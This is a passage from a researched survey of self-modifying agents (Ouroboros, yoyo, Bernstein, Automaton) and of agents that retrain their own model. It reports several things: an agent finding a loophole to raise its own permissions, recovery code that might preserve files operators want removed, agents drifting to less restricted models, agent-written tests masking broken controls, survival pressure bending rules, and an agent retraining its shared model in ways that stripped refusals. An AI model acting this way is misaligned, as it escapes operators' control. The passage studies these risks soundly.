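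The high rate shows that the reviewers don't approve everything, but not how many of the rejected edits were dangerous, how many had small mistakes that the agent then corrected, or how many bad edits got through. Hope's own error log gives some reason to doubt the quality of its repairs. The log records recurring failures with their causes and intended fixes, and by August it listed 40 classes of error and 659 recurrences.

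The size of Hope's code is another concern. One of the February principles was that the entire codebase should fit in a model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. At roughly ten tokens a line, Hope's 175,755 lines would be about 1.8 million tokens. The desktop version's deep self-review, which sends the agent's code and main memory files to one model, does not run above about 850,000 tokens. If Hope has a similar limit, no reviewer can read the whole program at once, and a reviewer that sees only part of it is more likely to miss how a change affects the rest.

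### Benchmarks with evolution switched off

The developers tested Ouroboros on several benchmarks. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, it solved 86.74% of the tasks using the model Claude Opus 5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 83.8% using a different model, Claude Fable 5. On OSWorld-Verified, where an agent operates a computer through its graphical interface, Ouroboros scored 90.69% with Opus 5, which the developers describe as higher than any previously reported result.

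The Terminal-Bench lead is small enough to be due to chance. As Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* notes, the benchmark has 89 tasks, so five attempts at each would make 445 trials. If both systems ran 445 independent trials, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be:

√(0.8674 × 0.1326 / 445 + 0.838 × 0.162 / 445) ≈ 0.024

The lead of 2.9 percentage points is about 1.2 times this. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much in roughly one comparison out of five. This is only a rough guide, because repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. The models also differ, so even a real lead could come from Opus 5 and not from the Ouroboros harness.

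The developers called 86.74% the best result reported on the benchmark, but OpenAI had already reported 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.9% for a version that used several agents, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). However, results from different test set-ups are hard to compare. GPT-5.5 scored 88.0% in OpenAI's tests and about 81% with the harness Anthropic used, a gap more than twice Ouroboros's lead.

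Newer models have since overtaken Ouroboros. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra with Codex CLI at 87.4% in September, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports 87.64% for Claude Opus 5.5 with Terminus 2, a general-purpose harness from the benchmark's developers. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports 91.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. An ordinary harness with a newer model can therefore match Ouroboros's result. Top scores are also close to the benchmark's maximum, and its organisers have released a harder successor, on which the best models scored about 34% at launch.

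On SWE-bench Pro, Ouroboros and Codex CLI were statistically tied. Both agents sometimes found the published solution through a web search or in the project's Git history, so the developers excluded any problem where either agent had done so. They report that these exclusions reversed their interpretation of the raw gap between the agents. They also acknowledge that some of the benchmark's tasks are defective. Razzhigaev published records of the runs in *Ouroboros benchmark evidence*, so other researchers can examine how the agent got its answers.

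The developers switched evolution off and tested frozen copies of the agent, so these scores show how good the harness was at one moment, not how much self-modification improved it. Freezing the agent was a sensible way to get a stable result, since an agent that rewrites itself halfway through a benchmark is no longer the same agent. Hope evolves on a separate line of code, so its 1,085 commits can't explain the scores.

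The developers have not reported running the February code and the August code on the same tasks with the same model, as Zhang and colleagues did when they compared the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent with its descendants. Such a comparison would help show how much the code changes improved Ouroboros. Even if the gain were large, the developers would still need to separate the effect of the agent's own changes from the effect of those that people wrote or proposed. For now, Ouroboros shows that a self-modified harness can compete with the best commercial ones, but not that self-modification made it competitive.

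CL-Bench, which measures whether an agent improves over a series of related tasks, was the closest thing to a test of learning. Ouroboros achieved a normalised reward of 0.2301, a record at the time, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could keep notes between tasks but couldn't change its own code. The notes helped in several subjects but failed when the structure of the data changed. Some were out of date or came from the wrong subject, and the agent sometimes wrote down a useful lesson only after the failure that the lesson could have prevented.

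### What went wrong, and who sets the controls

The developers report no recorded case of the agent resisting an operator's attempt to shut it down. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence comes from observing one long-running agent, not from an experiment designed to provoke resistance.

The developers also describe an incident in which nearly all of the agent's uncommitted work disappeared from its working folder. A rescue mechanism already in the code activated before an operator reset the system. Saving lost work is useful, and the developers don't present this as disobedience. But they worry that recovery code can start running during self-directed work, and that a mechanism that preserves the agent's files could one day preserve something the operator wants to remove. They conclude that such mechanisms may evolve with the agent, but the power to halt it, replace it or roll it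 back must stay outside the agent.

Other failures were more ordinary. In some benchmark runs, the agent had access to the operator's home folder, so it could leave task files on their real desktop. In another test, resetting a virtual machine changed its network address, so agents working in parallel could end up controlling the wrong machine. In April, joi-lab closed a loophole the agent had found that let it raise its own permission level.

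The developers' most distinctive warning is about agents that choose their own model provider. Ouroboros can use models from several companies, and switching may take only a small settings change. The new model might be more capable, refuse fewer dangerous requests, be easier for outsiders to manipulate, or cost far more, while the agent looks the same to its users. An evolving agent could start choosing a less restricted model simply because it completes more tasks. The developers therefore record and audit model changes as they do code changes.

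An agent could also become less cautious by learning from experience, even if its model stays the same. *Ouroboros and the Self-Developing Agent* cites research by Huang and colleagues, who found that experience from harmless tasks can make other self-evolving agents more likely to act when they should refuse. According to the post, Codex CLI is safer because people review changes to its rules and the operating system limits what it can do. The second reason is stronger, because Ouroboros also restricts edits to its constitution, but its developers say that fully isolating its files would require a stronger sandbox than their current setup.

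All these protections depend on the copy's owner, who chooses the budget, the permission mode, the reviewing models and whether a reviewer compares each change with the whole codebase. In some configurations of the desktop version, the model that checks unfamiliar tools for safety is unavailable. The program then shows a warning and continues, although its fixed restrictions still apply. The owner can also make the April version accessible over a network without setting a password.

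The licence allows anyone to change the code, so owners can change much more than the settings. codyassistantgs's *Ouroboros*, a fork of the February version, calls the agent "a helpful AI" instead of a "digital being", although the agent still rewrites its own source code. NullLabTests' *Aurogene*, which started from the same version, instead has an agent that "sets its own goals" and has a new constitution. A model company can cut off a copy that relies on its hosted models, but the desktop version can also run on a model stored on the owner's computer.

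## yoyo and other small repositories that rewrite themselves

Smaller projects often keep a change if the program still builds and its tests pass, which is a simpler selection rule than Ouroboros's panel of reviewing models. A typical example is yoyo, a free coding agent that runs in a terminal. Its developer, Yuanhao, started it on 28 February 2026 with about 200 lines of Rust, built on a library that supplies the basic agent loop. Yuanhao says the agent has written all its code since then.

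### A session every eight hours

yoyo evolves on GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts on GitHub's computers. The schedule in yoyo's *scripts/evolve.sh* starts the script every hour, but a session normally goes ahead only if eight hours have passed since the last one. The default model is Claude Opus 4.6.

In each session, the agent reads its source code, its journal and the requests that users have filed on GitHub, where other people can vote them up or down. It plans an improvement, edits the code and runs the build and the tests. It commits the change if they pass and restores the old version if they fail. It then replies to the users concerned and writes a journal entry. The first four days cost about $12 in model fees, according to *My 200-line baby agent has one goal* (liyuanhao, 2026), posted on the forum Hacker News.

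Yuanhao gave yoyo one fixed goal, to become an open-source coding agent that rivals Claude Code. Its identity file, *Who I Am*, defines success with the question "could a real developer choose me over Claude Code for real work?" The file forbids the agent from modifying anything except its own source code, keeping a change that fails the build or the tests, or deleting its journal, and it requires the agent to write tests before adding features. The agent may run any shell command and use the internet.

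A separate list protects certain files, including the script that runs each session. In early April the agent opened an issue asking a person to make a one-line change to that script. The agent followed the rule in that case, but the identity file is only text, and the agent could break the rules in it and still pass every test.

### What 100,000 lines of code show

On 19 March, yoyo had more than 18,000 lines of Rust and 832 tests. It had 31,000 lines and 1,346 tests by 24 March, after 24 days, and 42,000 lines and about 1,700 tests by 6 April. On 15 June, day 107, it had over 100,000 lines and 3,800 tests. The agent was still publishing new versions in late August.

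Like Hope's commits, this growth shows persistence, but it is weak evidence of how well the program works, because the line count includes almost anything the agent writes. yoyo's journal records that one source file had 3,383 lines in April, of which only 746 handled commands and nearly all the rest were tests. It also records that in March the agent deleted more than 3,000 lines of dead duplicate code, which made the program tidier but reduced the line count.

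Some of the code solved a problem that didn't exist. The agent saw cancelled sessions in GitHub's records, concluded that the schedule was stopping its work midway, and built a system of time limits, with tests, to prevent this. A person then pointed out that GitHub had only removed duplicate jobs from the queue. The agent checked the records, agreed, and left the unused code in place.

The number of tests is no better as a measure of skill, since the agent writes a few for each feature, whether or not anyone needs it. An outside benchmark would be more informative, but yoyo doesn't seem to have one. The agent created a small benchmark script on day 21 and deleted it the next day because it hadn't become useful. It also keeps a list of Claude Code features it lacks, but a feature marked as finished on that list can still work badly.

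Some evidence suggests that people use yoyo. SourcePulse's *yoyo-evolve* listed 1,703 stars in April and 52 issues in the previous 30 days, though the agent files some issues itself. Two strangers donated $200 and $1,000. Users have also found serious faults, which suggests that at least a few tried the agent on their own work. The main fix in the release covering days 87 to 132 addressed a complaint that yoyo stopped partway through a plan and needed prompting to continue. This is a basic weakness in a coding agent, and it remained after three months of evolution.

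None of this answers the question in the identity file. Yuanhao could test it by giving yoyo and Claude Code the same model and the same unfamiliar tasks. Testing the original 200-line version as well would show how much the agent's changes had helped. Ouroboros also lacks this comparison.

### An easy pattern to copy

yoyo's *Grow Your Own Agent* tells readers to copy the repository and edit two files, one for the new agent's goals and rules and one for its tone of voice. They also need an account with a model company. The goal that is fixed for yoyo is therefore easy for the owner of a copy to replace.

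GrayCodeAI's *iterate* uses the same method but is written in a different language, Go. Every four hours the agent reads its code, journal and issues, makes a change, and commits it if the build and tests pass. Its identity file, personality file and GitHub label for user requests have the same names as yoyo's. Its instructions for modifying itself, *evolve*, also use Claude Code as the benchmark and include the question of whether a real developer could use the agent for real work. The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, but GrayCodeAI published *iterate* as a separate program, so it wouldn't appear in GitHub's count of yoyo's forks.

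Other developers have built their own versions from scratch. One wrote on the website of ngrok, a networking company, that "everyone's building coding agents that modify themselves", and used one called bmo almost exclusively for two weeks. Daily use by its author is a more demanding test of an agent than a test suite, but it doesn't produce a score.

### When the agent writes its own tests

A change to yoyo only has to pass the tests, so a major improvement and a pointless new command are treated alike. The Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark, by contrast, gives a better agent a higher score. Yoyo's rule keeps the program from breaking in ways the tests cover, but any progress towards rivalling Claude Code depends on what the model chooses to work on, and it can choose poorly. For twelve days, the agent's journal listed permission prompts, which let users approve file changes before the agent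 makes them, as an upcoming task. The agent built other features first, then finished the prompts in one session.

The rule can also accept a change that makes the agent worse. Suppose the agent's file editor replaces text only if it finds an exact match, and the agent changes it to accept near matches too. The agent writes five tests, each with a file containing one near match, and all five pass. The older tests also pass, since they use exact matches. Then a user opens a file with two similar functions, and the editor changes the wrong one without any warning. The previous version would have reported an error.

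An older test might have required an error when there was no exact match. That test would fail, but the agent could reasonably decide that it was out of date and rewrite it, as programmers often do when they change a feature on purpose. But the same misjudgement can produce the new code, the new tests and the decision to change the old test, so no independent check is left to catch it.

Several of yoyo's real faults were simpler, in that each part worked but the parts weren't connected. On day 24 the agent added an audit log, a record of every tool it uses, with eight tests of how the log shortens long entries. On day 34 it discovered that the switch to turn the log on did nothing. On day 25 it became able to delegate work to helper agents, and on day 35 it found that these helpers ignored the user's limits on which folders they could touch. The log and the folder limits both exist to keep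 the agent under control, and a user could have relied on either for days without knowing it had failed.

The image feature had the same weakness. The tests checked that the program encoded pictures correctly, but none sent a picture through to the model. yoyo was sending images as plain text, so the model couldn't process them as pictures, and the bug went unnoticed until a user found it.

A bad test can also block good changes. Between days 42 and 44, the agent's commits kept vanishing soon after it made them, even when they only edited documentation. The agent eventually traced this to a test it had written to prevent errors. The test ran Git's command for undoing the latest commit in the agent's real repository, so testing a change could remove it. All 83 tests the agent reported on were passing at the time. The agent deleted the faulty test and then blocked destructive Git commands during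 testing, which prevents similar mistakes.

yoyo does use one tool for checking its tests. Mutation testing makes small deliberate errors in the code, such as reversing a comparison, and sees whether any test fails. This exposes tests that check nothing. It can't tell whether a test expects the right thing, however. In the file editor example, the five tests might catch every deliberate error in the matching code and still protect a bad design.

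### Bernstein's 30-day run

Another approach is to measure the agent's work before changing anything. Bernstein, a tool that runs several coding agents in parallel, has an experimental mode for this. Its developer, who uses the name chernistry, published results in Bernstein (2026) from a 30-day run on the tool's own code with a spending cap of $5 a day.

The mode can propose changes to settings and prompts, but it can't change Bernstein's program code, the scheduler, the safety layer or the "janitor", the part that checks finished work. For the first 14 days it only collected data on cost, speed and how often work passed the janitor's checks. It spent the next 14 days looking for possible improvements. From day 29 it could apply changes.

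The monitoring raised 17 alerts, of which 15 were noise. One of the real ones concerned a very large file that made a testing task take three times as long as usual. The other was an 8% rise in the cost of each task, because the testing agent ran the whole test suite every time. The system identified five opportunities and turned three into proposals:

| Proposal | Predicted effect | Outcome by day 30 |
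|---|---|---|
| Use a cheaper model, Claude Haiku, for documentation | Saves $0.31 a day | Applied on day 29 |
| Add a file-size check to the testing agent's prompt | Cuts time on large files by 23% | Awaiting more trials |
| Run only the relevant tests | Cuts the cost of testing tasks by 18% | Awaiting more trials |

The system didn't formally reject any of the three, so the net effect of the month was one changed line in a settings file. Before making that change, the system tried the cheaper model, Haiku, on three tasks, and it passed all of them. This is weak evidence, because a model that passed only 80% of the time would pass three tasks in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). During the observation period, Haiku had matched the more expensive model on documentation, with 96% of its work passing, but the tool assigned tasks by difficulty, so Haiku may have had the easier ones.

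Other figures for the month look more impressive:

| Measure | Day 0 | Day 30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Python files | 118 | 145 |
| Lines of code | 44,812 | 56,073 |
| Tests | 2,847 | 3,479 |
| Tests passing | 97.1% | 99.4% |
| Code-style errors | 15 | 8 |
| Open tasks | 112 | 88 |

The only self-modification came on day 29, too late to explain these gains. They came from the ordinary programming tasks that Bernstein's agents did during the month, which cost $131. Writing and testing the proposals cost another $19, which the saving would repay in about two months.

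The account is also inconsistent. It gives the cost of evolution as $47 and the total as $150 without reconciling them. It reports a rollback on day 23, six days before the system applied its first change. That change had a confidence score of 94%, below the 95% threshold in the published settings. According to ecosyste.ms, the public repository dates from 22 March, six days before the post. The run could have started in private, since chernistry wrote on Product Hunt about running agents the month before. Still, the figures are best treated as one developer's rough account.

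chernistry was more careful about a separate test of whether several agents do better than one. On 25 real GitHub issues, Bernstein solved 48% and a single agent solved 40%, a difference of two issues. chernistry called the effect negligible and declined to claim a win. The test compared ways of organising agents, so it doesn't show whether self-modification helped.

### What better checks would cost

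The most direct remedy for an agent writing its own tests is a set of held-out tasks, written by someone else, that the agent can't read or change. The new version must do at least as well on them as the old one. This would catch the faulty file editor if one of the tasks involved similar functions, and unlike a pass-or-fail suite, it could also show improvement.

Small improvements are expensive to detect, though. If an agent solves about half the tasks, distinguishing a gain of five percentage points from chance takes roughly 800 attempts with each version. At Bernstein's median cost of $0.38 per programming task, that is about $300 per version. According to the yoyo journal, $200 covers roughly a month of sessions, so a project of this size couldn't afford such a test after every commit. It could test each major release, or use fewer tasks and look only for large declines. The owner would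 also have to replace the tasks occasionally to limit overfitting.

Human review can catch a bad design that no one thought to test, but it takes up the time these projects are meant to save. Between days 24 and 107, yoyo grew by about 840 lines a day. A reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need nearly three hours a day to keep up, and more in practice because the agent also rewrites existing lines.

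A cheaper compromise is to store the last release's tests where the agent can't edit them and run every new version against them. A person would review a change only if it fails an old test or affects permissions, logging or the tests themselves. This costs almost nothing in model fees and would stop the agent from weakening old tests unnoticed so that its changes pass. It wouldn't have caught the dead audit switch, because no test covered it. A person reviewing the new logging code could have caught it by turning the log on and checking for output.

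## Automaton, an agent meant to pay for itself and copy itself

yoyo, Bernstein and Ouroboros all run on money from their owners or donors. Automaton is an open-source agent that is meant to earn the money for its own server and model, and that stops when it can't pay. If it earns more than it needs, it can rent another server and start a copy of itself there. Its creator, Sigil Wen, announced it on 17 February 2026 as the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", as Christopher reported in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (2026).

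Sigil Wen publishes the code under the name Conway Research. The essay that launched the project drew 5 million views, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview from that week. Development seems to have slowed soon after. In May, SourcePulse's *automaton* listed 4,524 stars for the repository, but the code had last changed a month earlier.

### The wallet, the balance and the rules

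Conway Research's *Automaton* describes a program that creates its own Ethereum wallet when it first starts. The wallet is a cryptographic key that controls digital money, here mostly stablecoins, which are tokens designed to stay worth one dollar each. The owner supplies a name and a "genesis prompt", the agent's first instructions. The agent then runs in the usual loop, with the balance added to the model's input each time. It can run commands on a Linux machine, put a service online, register a web address and send payments.

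Automaton pays through x402, a standard named after the web response code "402 Payment Required", which websites have hardly used since the 1990s. A server replies to a request with a price, the agent's wallet signs a payment, and the server fulfills the request. Nobody has to open an account or enter a card number.

The agent's behaviour depends on its balance. With enough money, it uses an expensive model and checks for work often. When funds run low, it switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops nonessential tasks. Close to zero, when it most needs to earn, it has its weakest model, which it uses as little as possible while looking for any source of income. It stops when the balance reaches zero.

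An Automaton can edit its source code, tools, skills and schedule while it runs. Conway Research says the program logs every edit, limits how often the agent can make them, and protects certain files. None of these controls tests whether an edit works, so Automaton checks each edit less strictly than yoyo does.

The protected files include a constitution of three rules, which every child inherits:

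1. Never harm people, deceive them, steal from them or break into other systems. This rule takes priority over the agent's survival.
2. Earn money only through "honest work that others voluntarily pay for", and never through spam or scams.
3. Never misrepresent what it is or does, and let its creator audit everything, but guard its reasoning and prompt against manipulation by strangers.

It isn't clear what the second rule allows. Sigil Wen's examples of how agents might earn money include Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. A trader's winnings there come mostly from other traders' losses, so betting there is hard to describe as work that others pay for.

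### What a child receives

To replicate, a parent rents a new virtual machine, puts money in the child's wallet, writes its genesis prompt and starts it. This is a harness-only copy, because the model stays on other people's servers.

Each child has its own wallet and can exchange messages with its parent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with two others. In one, all copies share a wallet, which the developer could empty to stop them. In the other, each copy has its own wallet but pays part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer these two arrangements at first, because both would let them profit from the copies. Automaton's separate wallets give the developer less control and no automatic income.

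Conway Research doesn't specify whether a child starts with its parent's edited code or with the standard release. This matters for any claim that Automatons evolve, because a child that starts with the standard release inherits only the prompt and the rules from its parent, and the parent's improvements to the code disappear when the parent stops.

### Who can stop a copy

Anyone can download the harness and run it on their own computer, but most of what an Automaton needs to run comes from a commercial service. Conway Cloud, Sigil Wen's hosting business, rents out the virtual machines and provides access to models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5. OKX's anonymous post *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* describes the harness as an open-source "body" that needs a closed "vital system". According to the post, requests to the models go through a Conway server that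 holds the accounts with the model companies.

| What a copy needs | Who could cut it off | How |
|---|---|---|
| A server | Conway, or the data centre that houses its machines | Delete the virtual machine or disconnect the hardware |
| A model | Conway, or the model company | Refuse the agent's requests or close Conway's account |
| Money | The stablecoin's issuer | Freeze the coins in the wallet |
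| A way to pay | Conway, or the operators of the payment network | Refuse the payments |
| A web address for customers | The domain registrar | Suspend the address, which cuts off income |

If the agent runs on its owner's computer, the owner can also end the program. For agents in the cloud, the commands Conway Research lists for creators show the agent's status, display its logs and add money. None of them stops the agent, although a creator may be able to stop it by no longer adding money.

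A model company acting alone might not stop an Automaton, because Conway offers models from several companies. Conway itself could stop every copy on its cloud at once. Qu and colleagues argue that a family of agents persists only if it starts new copies faster than other people shut them down, but no rate of copying on Conway's cloud would protect against such a shutdown.

However, these dependencies aren't permanent. Qu and colleagues point out that some other model services and cloud hosts accept cryptocurrency, so a developer could fork Automaton and connect it to several of them. The fork would be harder to stop, but each copy would still need a host and a model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, concludes that a wallet automates an agent but doesn't make it independent, because operators can still shut down the machines and models it uses.

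### The price of staying alive

Qu and colleagues say that an agent funds itself when its expected income over some period, E[R], at least covers its costs over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(server) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

The last term covers failed attempts, which use up model time without producing anything that a customer would pay for.

Other companies' prices give a rough idea of the amounts, though Conway's may differ. Dedalus Labs, which rents out virtual machines, charges about 4.5 cents an hour for one processor and 1.5 cents for each gigabyte of memory. A small server with one of each costs $1.44 a day. For the model, Qu and colleagues cite about $1 an hour for MiniMax M2.5, a cheap Chinese model. The total then depends on how many hours a day the agent uses it:

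| | Model runs all day | Model runs one hour a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Server, per day | $1.44 | $1.44 |
| Model, per day | $24.00 | $1.00 |
| Income needed to break even, per day | $25.44 | $2.44 |
| Income needed to break even, per 30 days | $763 | $73 |
| One week's running costs for a child | $178 | $17 |

These figures leave out tools, transaction fees and retries, so the actual cost would be higher. A better model would also cost far more. Fortune Cat, an agent that runs on Conway Cloud, puts the saving from smaller models at about 90%. If that is right, running a larger one all day would cost roughly $240.

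An agent needs a surplus to copy itself. Suppose a frugal agent earns $3 a day and spends $2.44. It saves 56 cents a day, so it needs about a month to give one child a week's running costs. If only one child in ten becomes self-supporting, the parent has to fund ten, at a cost of about $171, to leave one successor. That would take ten months, and the parent's income would have to hold steady throughout.

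### Has any Automaton paid its way?

Nobody has published evidence that an Automaton covered its costs without its owner's money.

Sigil Wen said in February that thousands of agents were running and checking GitHub for new versions, which shows at most that many people had installed the program. Wen was also subsidizing the agents heavily, and in the same interview described adding server credits $1,000 at a time, seeing agents use them up within minutes, and maxing out personal credit cards to keep up. TBPN Digest found Wen deliberately vague about which agents were making money, on the grounds that a trader with a profitable method doesn't advertise it. Christopher wrote at the time that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale.

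The owner of a trading agent can reasonably keep its wallet's address secret, because everyone can see payments on a public blockchain and those payments could reveal the agent's strategy. Secrecy is hard to justify for an agent that sells a service, since its owner could publish the address and let others compare customers' payments with the owner's deposits. The owner could still pose as a customer by paying from a second wallet, so a convincing test would need customers whom outsiders could identify.

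The most detailed account from an agent on Conway Cloud comes from Fortune Cat. *Surviving as an AI Agent* (Tiphis), a post the agent reportedly wrote itself, describes more than 230 hours of operation and a remaining balance of $7.61. The post lists "revenue models that actually work", chiefly writing technical articles for tips, but gives no income figure and ends by asking for a tip. At the prices above, $7.61 would last about three days if the model ran for an hour a day, or seven hours if it ran continuously.

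Fortune Cat had also started 371 child agents, all of which had stopped. They were temporary workers, each with a task of at most four hours. Some failed because of network faults or because their parent had given them too little money. The count shows that starting a child is easy on Conway Cloud, but it isn't evidence that agents can fund their own replication from their earnings.

Other agents under similar pressure have mostly done badly. *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned* describes the agent behind samiopenlife, which had a budget of $30 a day and tried five ways of making money. All five had failed within 40 days. On one platform, clients rejected every bid it made for work. It earned about 63 cents a day, which wouldn't pay for the small server. Build or Die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that stopped running on a similar platform, where agents must pay to keep running. Users shut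 some of them down, and others ran out of money. The list doesn't show how many agents survived.

Qu and colleagues cite one encouraging case, an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, slightly more than the cost of running MiniMax M2.5 continuously, but it is income before expenses. The agent earned about ten cents a post. Fortune Cat's publishing site allows two articles a day, which would earn 20 cents at that rate.

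Felix, an agent built on OpenClaw, is a much larger success. Mixergy's *How Nat Eliason’s OpenClaw earned $177,417* reports that it took in nearly $200,000 in about two months from products, services and software for other agents. Felix shows that a business built around an agent can bring in far more than a server costs. But Nat Eliason, an entrepreneur, operates it, so it doesn't show that an agent can find customers and stay solvent on its own.

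Qu and colleagues propose four levels of agent. A level 1 agent depends on a sponsor, a level 2 agent pays for itself, a level 3 agent also survives by copying itself, and a level 4 agent also adapts its own code. Automaton has code for the functions of all four levels, but the published evidence places its instances at level 1. In April, Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that any agent could support itself for long. They cited a 2025 test in which leading agents completed 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Models have improved a great deal since, so that figure probably understates what an agent could earn now.

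### Money as a selection rule

Automaton selects agents by whether they can pay their bills. This rule has an advantage over yoyo's because yoyo writes many of the tests used to judge its changes, while an Automaton needs money from someone else and can't produce it by editing its own code.

But a balance is a slow and noisy measure of how well an agent works. If an agent with $10 breaks its own payment page, it can run for four more days at $2.44 a day, then stop without any sign of which edit was to blame. Another agent that does nothing useful but wins $100 on a bet can run for 41 days. A dollar obtained by fraud or deposited by the owner also counts the same as a dollar from a satisfied customer, so a bad agent can keep running as long as its owner keeps adding money.

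Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, a blockchain computing project, built Spore.fun, an earlier experiment in which AI agents issue tokens and breed. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who hold a parent's token vote on the character and purpose of its children. If the total value of an agent's tokens falls below a set level, the agent "dies" and its remaining money goes back to its parent. The project produced at least three generations.

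In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied Spore.fun as an attempt at open-ended evolution, in which new forms keep appearing. Earlier simulations such as Tierra, where small programs competed for a computer's memory, had usually stopped producing anything new. Researchers have suggested that open-ended evolution needs a system open to the outside world, and Spore.fun was connected to a live market. But a token's price depends on what speculators expect other people to pay for it, so an agent could survive by being entertaining or well publicised. Automaton's rule is closer to a test of useful work, provided that the owner stops paying for the agent. In Spore.fun, by contrast, people stayed involved in the creation of each new agent through voting.

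EternalSeedBox, a newer system, comes closer than Automaton to renting machines on the open market. It pays in Bitcoin for each new copy's server on a third-party marketplace. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026), which presents the system, calls it the first self-replicating economic agent to obtain commercial infrastructure this way. Automaton appeared months earlier, but its standard set-up rents servers from its creator's cloud.

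### The argument over economic autonomy

Sigil Wen argues that models are already intelligent enough to do useful work and that their lack of autonomy now holds them back. An agent can write a web service, but a person still has to log in, rent the server and approve the payment. Computing costs money, so an agent without a sponsor has to make something that people will buy. Wen expects most agents to fail and a few to do very well, as with start-ups. Wen also says it is safer to develop such agents in public than in secret.

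Publishing the code helps outsiders find faults in the harness, but it doesn't let them see what thousands of private instances are doing. It also makes the code available to anyone who wants to delete the three rules.

COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* objects to the design's central incentive. An agent about to run out of money has a reason to interpret "harm" and "honest work" in whatever way lets it continue, and a written rule can't prevent this. COAI Research adds that the program protecting the constitution is part of the code the agent can edit. It also criticises the third rule for permitting secrecy, but this seems overstated, since an agent that holds money and obeys strangers would soon lose the money, and the rule still forbids deception and gives the creator full access.

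COAI Research's broader worry is gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI systems take over that work, institutions will have less reason to care what people want, and people could gradually lose influence without any sudden takeover. COAI Research argues that competition for human customers won't prevent this once agents mainly trade with each other, because they will no longer have to please people to stay in business.

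This is a serious argument about an economy full of capable agents, but Automaton itself has added little to the danger so far. An agent that can't pay for a small server isn't displacing many workers, and company-owned agents could cause the same loss of influence without having their own wallets. COAI Research accepts that current versions probably can't do serious harm. It is more immediately concerned that nobody is clearly responsible for an agent without an operator, which is both a legal and a technical problem.

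Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied to Sigil Wen on 19 February: "Bro, this is wrong." He objected that such agents lengthen the "feedback distance" between humans and AI, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. He said that for now this produces "slop" instead of solving people's problems, and that with more powerful AI it raises the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity. The agent with 2,000 blog posts at ten cents each is some evidence for the claim about slop. Buterin also questioned whether these agents are sovereign, since they still rely on a few centralised model companies, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*.

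Nader Dabit, a software developer, defended the project by arguing that much progress in cryptocurrency came from people who built strange things before anyone saw the point of them. Christopher agrees that there should be more such experiments but wants them in controlled settings. One useful experiment would be to give identical Automatons either a full or a nearly empty balance, offer each the same well-paid but dishonest job, and count how many in each group accept. If the agents with little money accepted more often, that would support COAI Research's claim that the pressure to survive weakens the rules.

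## Agents that retrain the model they run on

Automaton, yoyo and Ouroboros normally use commercial models through a paid account, so they can rewrite their own code but not the model's weights. Some model companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on a small set of examples), but the company keeps the weights and sets the terms. An agent that runs on a downloaded model and has permission to overwrite the weights file is not subject to these limits.

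A change to the weights can also affect software other than the agent. If an agent retrains a model that also answers customers' questions and summarises contracts, those services will change when they next load the model, even though nobody has edited their code, whereas a broken file editor in yoyo affects only yoyo's users. A fingerprint like the one Ouroboros computes for its commits would show that the weights had changed, but not how the model's behaviour had changed. A reviewer would have to compare the old and new models' outputs on many inputs, and could still miss a change that none of those inputs brought out.

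### A repair that became a retraining

In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular published an experiment in which one instance of an open-weight model powered a coding agent, and another instance of the same model powered an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain requests, such as adding a column to a table, into "kelp", a query language that the researchers had invented. The application initially scored 0% on held-out queries.

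The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, and tools for testing, training and deploying models. It identified the model it shared with the application as the source of the errors, fine-tuned it, and deployed the new version for the application and future instances of the agent to use.

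More capable models were more likely to choose fine-tuning as the repair. Agents were also more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's own code. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

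The set-up made retraining a natural choice. The model lacked knowledge of kelp, and fine-tuning is a standard way to teach a model something new, so a human engineer with the same instructions might have done the same. The experiment therefore shows that self-modification can be a side effect of ordinary maintenance, but it isn't evidence that the agent wanted to change itself. An owner could easily overlook this kind of self-modification because the agent isn't advertised as self-modifying.

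Irregular also found that a retrained model could memorise confidential details and repeat them later, even after it lost access to their source. Retraining could also remove refusals the model had learned. Both kinds of change affected every service and agent that shared the model. Irregular recommends separate controls on whether an agent may change the model and on how people test and approve the result. A simple way to implement the first is to run the agent under an account that can read the weights file but can't write to it or choose which file the services load.

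Agents are quickly getting better at retraining models. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports results from PostTrainBench, a test in which an agent has ten hours on one GPU to retrain a small model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% in March 2026. By August, Opus 5 had reached 34.1% and Fable 5 had reached 41.8%. A harness called Locus raised Opus 5 to 44.7%. These agents retrain a model other than the one they run on, so the scores measure only the skill that self-retraining would need.

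### Editing weights without training

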